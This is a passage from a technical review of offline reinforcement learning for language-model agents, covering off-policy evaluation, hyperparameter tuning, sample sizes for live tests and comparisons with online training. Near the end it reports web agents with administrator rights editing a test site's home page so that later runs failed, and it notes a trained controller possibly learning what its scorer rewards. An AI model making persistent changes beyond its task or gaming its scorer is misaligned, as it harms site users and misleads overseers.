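Mostly one can't, although offline checks can rule out some bad policies. In ordinary supervised learning, a developer compares versions of a model by their loss on held-out data. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy has no equivalent test, because running it in the true environment means leaving the offline setting.

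Training metrics are poor substitutes for live trials. The weighted cloning loss depends on the temperature, so losses from runs with different temperatures can't be compared directly. The plain cloning loss on held-out logs rises whenever the policy departs from the logged behaviour, whether the change is good or bad. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines overfitting as an extremely low training loss together with a poor return, but a developer can't observe the return offline.

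The critic's own estimate can be worse than no estimate, because it can rate a much worse policy above the clone. In the remote-control example, the critic wrongly values throwing the remote control in the garbage can at 1.2. Its estimate for the cloned agent is 0.61, close to the true value of 0.60. But for a policy that chooses the armchair 10% of the time, the sofa 5% and the garbage can 85%, its estimate is 1.15, while the true value is 0.13. An estimate above 1 is impossible in ALFWorld, so an alert developer would catch this error. If the critic had valued the garbage can at 0.8, the estimate would be 0.81, which is possible and still well above the clone's.

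### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from attempts that other policies made. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the logged attempts. Each attempt $\tau$ gets the weight

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimate is the average of weight times return. An attempt that the new policy would make twice as often as the behaviour policy counts double. With enough data the estimate is correct, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take.

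The weight is the product of the ratios at every step, so it can become very large or very small over a long attempt. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take each action in a 30-step attempt, the weight is about 237. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.001. When each step's ratio is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance under the behaviour policy, a log of 10,000 attempts gives about as much information as 12 attempts by the new policy. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, it gives about as much as 3,100 attempts, so the method could in principle be used to evaluate a second stage that barely changes the policy.

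The way developers collect logs greatly limits what reweighting them can show about the second stage. STEP-HRL's cloned executor always writes its most likely command, so it writes that command with probability 1 and any other with probability 0. If the new executor prefers a different command, the logs don't contain the result of that command, and no weighting can supply it.

Software that repairs commands is another source of error. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* examines an ALFWorld attempt in which the agent tried to go to a garbage can where it was already standing. The collection software found no matching valid command, so it ran "go to cabinet 1" instead. The correct ratio for that step would have to account for every text that the software turns into the cabinet command, which is not feasible.

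### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a new critic for the policy under test. For each logged step, the new policy picks a command in the next state, and the critic's value for that command goes into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[Q(s', a')\big]$$

Once the critic is trained, the estimate is the average value it gives to the policy's commands in the starting states. Averaging avoids the upward bias of taking a maximum, and the method doesn't multiply importance ratios. But the critic still has to extrapolate, as in Q-learning, when the new policy writes a command that is missing from the log. If the second stage moved towards overrated commands, the critic may overrate the same ones, because it learned from the same log.

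For language-model agents, even computing the expectation over an agent's possible commands is awkward, because the model doesn't supply a probability for each one. The implementation in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* therefore used the highest-valued action instead of the one the agent would choose, so its result hardly depended on the agent being tested.

### How the estimators did on agents

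The same paper tested these methods on released agents. For ScienceWorld, the log came from a cloned agent, and the policy under test was the same agent after ETO, the preference-based second stage. The researchers made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random valid ones. They ran each version live to find its true score, then checked whether each estimator ranked the five versions correctly. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. The mean also includes two question-answering tests. The two ALFWorld columns are successive versions of one agent.

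| Estimator | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld, earlier | ALFWorld, later | WebShop | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.21 | −0.82 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.61 |
| The same, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.21 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Both combined (doubly robust) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Learned world model | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

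The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and the combined method produced one estimate of about 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1. The researchers attribute the good results of rescaled importance sampling to ties that arise when weights become too small for the computer to represent. Fitted Q-evaluation initially had a correlation near 0.9 in every setting because its formula lowered the estimate in proportion to the share of random actions, which would have ranked the versions correctly for any agent. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a separate critic for each version.

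The paper's own method is a world model, a small network that learns from the log to predict what the environment would return. The agent writes a command, the network predicts a compressed form of the next observation and a reward, and the two alternate until the simulated attempt ends. This method needs no probability ratios. Its rankings are the best in the table, but its scores are far from the truth. For the earlier ALFWorld agent, it predicted 55% success when the true rate was 15%. When every action was random, it still predicted 54%, although the true rate was 0%. Each ranking covers only five versions, and the 95% interval for the earlier ALFWorld agent's correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Replacing a quarter of the actions with random ones is also a cruder change than most second stages make.

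The world model's training losses did not show which version would give accurate estimates. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this kind of problem a "chicken-and-egg situation" because the evaluator has its own settings, and choosing them requires another evaluator.

### How much the settings matter

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the performance of offline algorithms varies across reasonable hyperparameter settings, so a developer cannot rely on published values for the second stage. The paper also suggested that a carefully chosen critic can rank policies reliably.

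Zhen and colleagues found that STEP-HRL performed worse when they raised or lowered the advantage temperature from 0.95, although chance may explain part of the drop. It performed better with an expectile parameter of 0.9 than with lower values.

Comparing final performance means running each agent, so these settings were chosen using live trials. The sweep also affects how far to trust the headline scores. Zhen and colleagues list training tasks, seen test tasks and unseen test tasks, but no separate tasks for choosing settings. GLIDER's tests of different data mixtures used the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. If four settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring setting will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. This inflation is smaller when all four run on the same tasks, because the scores then share some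 of their error.

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most offline reinforcement-learning papers report results for the best settings, and that conservative Q-learning's step size was tuned on live performance. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that the most important setting, how closely the new policy must follow the original one, may also be the hardest to choose offline, because choosing it requires knowing when the evaluation method stops being trustworthy. Its method lets the user adjust that setting while the policy runs.

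### Counting the live trials

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, studied how the ranking of algorithms changes with the number of trained policies a developer can try live. They took published results for many settings of each algorithm and calculated the expected score of the best policy among a few picked at random. The table shows returns on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

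| Policies tried live | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (3 settings) | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning (30 settings) | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

A paper that reported only the last column would show a large advantage for conservative Q-learning, but a developer with three trials would do better with cloning. Cloning was also competitive at small budgets in simulated finance, energy and industrial-control tasks.

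The paper then compared ways of choosing which policies to try. Fitted Q-evaluation, the critic's prediction error and closeness to the logged actions each worked best in some settings, and random choice was often competitive when the budget was small. Closeness to the logged actions did reasonably well overall, but it is not much help for the two-stage recipe, since the policy closest to the log will usually be the clone.

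Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, object that counting policies assumes each trial gives an accurate score, so they count single attempts instead. In their simulations, the tuning procedure shares a fixed number of attempts among eight policies, giving more to those that look promising or have had few. They found some policies, which they call distractor policies, with a lower average return but a higher best return than their rivals. On one Hopper dataset, as more policies were tried once each, a distractor at first became more likely to score highest.

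Success-or-failure tasks have a similar problem. If one agent succeeds 75% of the time and another 70%, and each gets ten attempts, the worse agent will do at least as well as the better one about half the time.

### Reading the training curves

Kumar, Singh and colleagues check the critic for overfitting and underfitting instead of estimating returns. They track the average Q-value of the logged actions during training. With conservative Q-learning, this average should rise at first, because the penalty pushes logged values up. If it later falls, the run is overfitting, and they recommend using the last checkpoint at the peak. If the critic's prediction error or the penalty stays large, the run is underfitting and needs a more capable network. On two real robot-arm tasks where training had failed completely, following this advice raised success to 70%.

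Kumar and colleagues used the workflow in their 2022 comparison, where it turned many losses to cloning into wins. On a medium-sized maze with expert data, it raised conservative Q-learning's score from 20.8% to 55.9%, just above cloning's 53.2%. On a large maze, conservative Q-learning scored 0% before and after tuning, while cloning scored 4.8%. The workflow therefore helps on average but doesn't guarantee a policy better than the clone.

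It also transfers poorly to GLIDER and STEP-HRL, which build on IQL. IQL has no penalty that pushes logged values up, so a peak in the average has no clear meaning. In the original IQL, the policy also doesn't affect the critic, so the curve is the same for every temperature and can't help to choose one.

### A small live test against the clone

The remaining option is to screen with offline checks and use a limited number of live attempts to test only whether the new agent beats the clone. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* suggests a similar split.

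1. **Set tasks aside.** Before cloning, the developer reserves several hundred training tasks that neither stage will use. The benchmark's test tasks stay untouched until all choices are final.
2. **Keep the cloned checkpoint**, along with regular checkpoints from the second stage.
3. **Track the distance from the clone.** On held-out logged states, the new policy writes commands, and the developer uses their log-probabilities to estimate its KL divergence from the clone. A distance near zero means there is nothing to test. A sudden jump, especially with a rising variance of log-probabilities, is a reason to drop the checkpoint. Distance alone doesn't show whether the change is good: with Digi-Q's critic, the policy that fell below the clone and the one that did best had moved about equally far.
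4. **Run a short trial** of 20 or 30 tasks, which will catch invalid commands and outright collapse but not small differences.
5. **Run one finalist and the clone on the same reserved tasks**, from the same starting states, and count the tasks that only one of them solves.

Pairing saves many attempts, because tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, say nothing about which is better. Let $d$ be the share of tasks that exactly one agent solves and $\delta$ the difference in success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is approximately:

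$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table applies this to a 5-point improvement.

| Only the new agent succeeds | Only the clone succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 15% | 10% | about 780 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | about 1,250 |

The last row is what one would expect if the agents succeeded 75% and 70% of the time and their results were unrelated. Testing them on separate sets of tasks would also take about 1,250 tasks each. A second stage that stays close to the clone should be nearer the top of the table. ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks are too few for any row. Even at the second row's 15% disagreement, the difference would have to be at least about 9 points to be detected reliably.

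For partial-credit scores such as ScienceWorld's, the formula becomes $n = 7.85\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score difference on a task. If $\sigma$ is 30 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 280 tasks. The short trial gives a rough estimate of $\sigma$.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks give less information than attempts at new ones. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a small controller with advantage weights to decide when an agent should retrieve information, check its work or submit. They tested it on 20 held-out tasks per setting, with nine attempts at each. If results from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those 180 attempts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The controller scored higher than a cloned one in all eight settings, but slightly lower than the original, untrained controller in three.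 The same scoring procedure supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what the scorer rewards. An offline measure of the data seemed to predict the gains, but it became much less predictive after Yi and Song recalibrated the scorer for coding tasks.

A live test takes a modest number of steps where a simulator exists. Running two agents on 470 ALFWorld tasks takes about 12,500 steps at 13.3 steps per attempt, and more if many attempts fail and run to the 50-step limit. Collecting STEP-HRL's extra attempts probably took around 85,000 steps. Where no live test is possible, the clone is the safer choice unless the log contains a lot of poor behaviour, which is where the cloning bounds are weakest.

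## Is offline training still worthwhile when agents can practise live?

Offline training is worthwhile when live attempts are slow, expensive or risky. The case for it is weaker when a fast simulator can run hundreds of thousands of steps, because live practice on that scale can match or beat it. Published scores for online methods vary too much between papers for any single comparison to be conclusive.

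### A comparison on ALFWorld

Zhang and colleagues compared Q-Evolve, which makes clipped updates to a cloned agent from a fixed log, with three online methods: PPO, GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO, like GRPO, has no critic and scores each attempt against others at the same task. Each method started once from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model and once from a cloned copy. The project page, *Q-Evolve* (2026), lists these success rates:

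| Method | Live steps | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 320,000 | 59.4% | 67.7% |
| RLOO | 320,000 | 56.4% | 36.6% |
| GRPO | 320,000 | 39.7% | 32.2% |
| Cloning | 0 | 74.9% | 62.3% |
| Cloning, then PPO | 320,000 | 72.6% | 77.6% |
| Cloning, then RLOO | 320,000 | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Cloning, then GRPO | 320,000 | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Q-Evolve, one round | 13,000 | 88.6% | 87.3% |

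Q-Evolve used about a twenty-fifth of the live steps and beat the best online run by 13.6 points on seen tasks and 9.7 on unseen ones. At an average of 13.3 steps per attempt, 13,000 steps is roughly 1,000 attempts, or one for every three training tasks.

Live practice also made some cloned agents worse. RLOO left the score on seen tasks unchanged but lowered it on unseen tasks by 10.9 points. There were only 134 unseen tasks, so that drop has a standard error of about 6 points and could be partly due to chance. GRPO raised the score on unseen tasks by 11.8 points but lowered it on seen tasks by 8.2. Agents trained by live practice therefore need to be compared with the clone, just as agents trained offline do.

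### How far to trust the online baselines

Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, and other groups report much higher scores for the same online methods. The table shows ALFWorld success for PPO without cloning, with two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Source | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | 54.4% | – |
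| *TrajEvolve* (2026) | 64.8% | 79.7% |
| Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO* | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 59.4% seen, 67.7% unseen |

The highest and lowest scores for the smaller model differ by 38.6 points. At 7 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues scored higher with PPO and no demonstrations than Zhang and colleagues did with Q-Evolve.

Different amounts of practice probably explain part of the gap. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) describes a common set-up that runs 128 attempts in parallel for each update, with up to 50 steps per attempt. If Liang and colleagues used the same numbers, their 150 updates took up to 960,000 steps, three times the budget in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The true figure would be lower, because successful attempts end early.

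The implementations differ too. Liang and colleagues calculate PPO's advantages once per turn, whereas an earlier, widely copied set of results used one advantage per token. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* also adds the agent's location and the objects it is holding to ALFWorld's default observations, which the paper reports are incomplete. This makes the task easier for any method.

The PPO and RLOO figures in the paper with the 54.4% result come from earlier reports and serve only as reference points. The smaller model's RLOO score, 69.7%, and its scores on all six task types are identical to those in Liang and colleagues' table, so the two tables probably report the same runs.

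Liang and colleagues' PPO result deserves more weight than the others because they had a reason to run PPO well. They wanted to show that their own method, which puts the critic and the policy in one language model, matches PPO with fewer computing resources, and matching a weak PPO would have meant little. Zhang and colleagues had no such reason. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, they report that PPO scores 22.1% on seen ALFWorld tasks and 29.1% on unseen ones, while behaviour cloning scores 60.0% and 67.2%. PPO scores that low suggest a failed run more than a limit of live practice.

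Q-Evolve's table is therefore good evidence that an offline stage can reach a high score with little practice, but weak evidence that extensive live practice would do worse.

The memory and time needed for live practice are also falling. Across their tests, Liang and colleagues' method used on average 24.8% less GPU memory than PPO and took 23.1% less time per update, because it does not need a separate critic. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 94.6% with the smaller model and 96.1% with the larger one.

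### Cost per training step

Chen and Yuille compared GRPO with Agentic-DPO, which trains on expert actions paired with the student's likely mistakes. On the retail tasks of $\tau$-bench, the 9-billion-parameter agent completed 41.4% of tasks after Agentic-DPO and 40.0% after GRPO. The standard deviations over three runs were 3.5 and 2.5 points, so the two methods performed about equally. With the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, Agentic-DPO scored 3.1 points higher.

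In wall time, one training step of Agentic-DPO took 1.6 times as long as a step of plain cloning. A GRPO step took 13.6 times as long, because GRPO has to run new conversations before every update. Total training time also depends on the number of steps. If GRPO reached its score in an eighth as many steps as Agentic-DPO, the two would take about the same time.

On StableToolBench, which tests tool calls, GRPO did worse than Agentic-DPO at every model size (88.6% against 94.1% at 9 billion parameters). Chen and Yuille explain that the four samples in a GRPO group often all get the same score, which makes every advantage zero. A cloned agent is right on most easy decisions, so cloning makes such groups more common. Agentic-DPO also skips easy decisions that the agent already gets right.

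### Dividing compute between demonstrations and practice

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) examines how to split a fixed compute budget between cloning and live practice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher attempted web tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student cloned its successful attempts. The researchers saved the student at regular intervals during cloning and continued training from several of these checkpoints with GRPO. The compute counted towards cloning also included the teacher's failed attempts.

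The experiments used two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ has 30 web tasks that a good agent finishes in 2 to 5 steps. WorkArena has 33 office tasks on a business website, most of which take 3 to 10 steps. "New goals" are fresh variations of the training tasks, and "new tasks" are ones the student never trained on.

| Agent | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
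|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Live practice only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Cloning only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Cloning, then live practice | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

Practice after cloning added 12.0 points on new MiniWoB++ goals and 7.0 on new WorkArena goals. It added only 2.4 points on new WorkArena tasks, which is close to the standard error. Practice without cloning barely helped on WorkArena because the untrained student almost never succeeded and so received almost no reward.

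The combination also used less compute. On MiniWoB++, pure cloning needed about 11 exaFLOPs (11 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to reach its best score on new tasks, and the combination matched that score with about 6. The best time to switch was early in cloning, but not at the very start.

These figures leave out the compute used to find good settings. The researchers ran 1,370 configurations of ten settings and estimated the effect of each setting by resampling the results 1,000 times. For the compute curves, they averaged the best two of ten practice runs and compared them with a cloning run from the top tenth. Both methods benefited from this selection, so a developer who can do only one run should expect worse results.

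Several of the best settings depended on how much behaviour cloning the student had done. Curriculum learning, which concentrates practice on half-mastered tasks, helped students that had done no cloning but hurt those that had. The limits that PPO and GRPO place on the size of each update slowed learning after a little cloning, but could stabilise it after a lot. A discount factor of about 0.5 worked best after a lot of cloning, while values above 0.9 worked well after little or none.

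The study has no offline reinforcement-learning arm, so it doesn't show whether an offline stage could replace some of the live practice. Its closest result comes from a second student, Qwen2.5-7B. After this student had cloned the teacher, the researchers trained it to clone its own successful attempts, which they found more stable than GRPO. This second stage raised its score by 8.0 points on new MiniWoB++ goals and 7.5 on new WorkArena goals. Those gains are close to the Llama student's, even though the method uses rewards only to discard failures. Much of the benefit of practice may therefore come from fresh data rather than the choice of learning algorithm.

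Neither stage helped with the hardest tasks. The student never solved 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks, such as sorting and filtering lists. The teacher often failed these as well, so there were few or no demonstrations to clone and few rewards to learn from.

### What live practice changes in an agent

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after GRPO training to find out where the gains from live practice come from. The starting models had not been trained to imitate an expert, so the results show the effect of practice on general-purpose models.

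They first had both versions of the model choose the next action 16 times from each of the same intermediate states. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, they could calculate the exact value of every action. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task, they scored the code by the tests it passed. The trained model chose better on only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states.

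The results changed when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the decision. The trained model then chose better on 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of programming states. When both versions continued from the same errors to the end of the task, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake and 38.5% in programming, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the original model.

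Live practice mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which cloning from expert demonstrations seldom teaches. An offline stage can teach recovery only where the log contains both the mistake and a successful recovery from it. In live practice, the training data come from the agent's current behaviour, so it keeps practising on its current mistakes as they change.

An agent that relies on recovery needs enough turns to recover. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved a programming task at least once in eight attempts under different turn limits.

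| Training | 25% of the full limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| GRPO at the full limit | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| GRPO with varied limits | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary GRPO made the model worse. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by drawing a random turn limit for each group of practice attempts and telling the model how many turns remained. This also slightly raised the score at the full limit.

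Another of their results is encouraging for offline methods. Under the original model, the trained model's individual actions were about as plausible as the original's own, but complete successful attempts were far more likely under the trained model. The improvement came from combining actions that were already plausible under the original model into successful sequences. Offline methods that stay close to the logged behaviour could in principle learn the same thing, if the log contains such sequences.

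### Moving from offline to online training

Developers can use both by adding a third stage that continues training the agent live after the offline stage, but the score often drops at the switch. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) continued training an IQL agent live on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its performance fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed the offline starting point by the end of a million steps. In most of the study's simulated-robot environments, a shorter live stage left the agent worse than before. A developer who can run only a short live stage may therefore have to stop before the agent recovers.

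Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trace the dip to the sudden change in training data. If training uses only new attempts, nothing keeps the critic accurate on the old ones. In one of their examples, the critic's prediction error on the logged data passed 1,000 within the first 100,000 live steps. Its values diverged, and the policy then learned from those wrong values.

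They split the best score of the live stage into three parts:

$$J_{\text{best}} = J_{\text{prior}} + \text{stability} + \text{plasticity}$$

The prior is the average return of the log or the score of the pretrained policy, whichever is higher. Stability is the largest drop below the prior, written as a negative number, and plasticity is the rise from the lowest score to the highest. If the pretrained agent succeeds 75% of the time, the log's average is lower, and the agent drops to 60% before rising to 90%, then the prior is 75, stability is −15 and plasticity is 30, which add up to 90.

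The best way to limit the fall depends on whether the pretrained policy or the log is better. When the policy is better, Li and colleagues expect methods that stay close to it to work best. One such method collects 5,000 new steps with the pretrained policy before making any update. When the log is better, the developer should keep training on it, for example by filling half of each batch with logged steps. When the two are about equal, either approach should work.

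Li and colleagues tested this prediction on 63 combinations of dataset, task and pretraining method. It was right in 45, and in three the result was the opposite. The prediction was most accurate when the logged data was better than the policy (19 of 23 correct) and least accurate when the two were about equal (2 of 8).

Under this rule, different language-model agents would need different methods. About 83% of the attempts in STEP-HRL's log succeeded, and the final agent solved nearly 98% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, so live training should keep the policy close to that agent. An agent that cloned flawless demonstrations but succeeds only 60% of the time should instead keep training on the demonstrations. However, all 63 tests of the rule used simulated robots and mazes, so it is untested on language models.

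The rule also requires measuring the pretrained policy live. Replacing that measurement with the critic's estimates cut the rule's accuracy from 71% to 51% and raised the share of backwards predictions from 5% to 30%.

Some language-model systems add a third stage of live practice. In DigiRL, Bai and colleagues continued training their phone agent on emulated phones with the same step filter. Success on unseen instructions rose from 62.8% to 71.9% on General tasks and from 45.8% to 67.2% on Web Shopping tasks. The gain was larger on Web Shopping, where success after offline training was lower.

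GLIDER's third stage trains only the planner. Hu and colleagues reason that the executor's skills, such as walking to the kitchen, carry over to new tasks because its rewards depend only on completing subtasks. They describe the executor as frozen in this stage, although it shares its weights with the planner. To test this, they left three ScienceWorld tasks out of the offline stage: testing conductivity, finding an animal and boiling a substance. GLIDER started higher, learned faster and finished higher on all three than AWAC and an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. GLIDER's offline training and hierarchy could also explain its lead, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of freezing the executor.

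The offline stage can make later practice harder. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that too much caution about unfamiliar actions leaves some good ones with almost no probability. Suppose each update uses 128 practice attempts, and each attempt reaches a certain state once. If the offline stage has cut a useful action's probability there to 0.1%, the chance that at least one attempt tries it is 12%. At 0.001%, the chance is 0.13%, so the agent would try the action in about one of every 780 updates.

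This is an argument for gentler offline stages when live practice will follow. The nearly flat weights in GLIDER and STEP-HRL leave most alternatives close to their cloned probabilities. A preference loss that treats every departure from the expert as a mistake suppresses harmless alternatives that the agent may need later. Ni and colleagues accept that caution suits a policy that will not be trained further, but add that an agent can keep a range of actions available and still avoid risks.

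### Where offline training keeps its advantage

Live practice depends on being able to undo mistakes. On WorkArena, some agents with administrator rights edited the website's home page to add a shortcut to an order form. The change stayed in place for later attempts, and other agents failed because the page looked different. This was a test site, so the researchers lost only some training data, but the same edit on a company's real site would have affected its staff.

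Agents also need to be judged differently when their actions are irreversible. Practice in a simulator that resets between attempts rewards an agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it, but a mistaken payment or a deleted database can't be undone. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues warn that a higher success rate does not guarantee better individual decisions. Training that compares single actions in recorded states, as Agentic-DPO does, targets those decisions directly, but no one seems to have tested whether it produces safer agents when actions are irreversible.

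At 128 attempts per update, training a customer-service agent for 150 updates would take 19,200 conversations with real customers. Many of these could go badly, since the cloned 9-billion-parameter model in Chen and Yuille's retail test failed almost 80% of its tasks. Developers can use simulated customers instead, but then the agent learns to deal with the simulator, which may be more patient or predictable than real customers.

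Sometimes agents have no live environment to practise in. Chen and Yuille could not run GRPO on Mind2Web because the benchmark consists of recorded web sessions without the step-level reward that GRPO needs. Agentic-DPO could still train on it, since it never executes the student's actions.

An organisation with a live system can also run one fixed agent under supervision, inspect the results, and train on them offline. Staff could plausibly review the roughly 1,000 attempts in Q-Evolve's single round, but not 19,200 attempts from an agent that changes after every batch.
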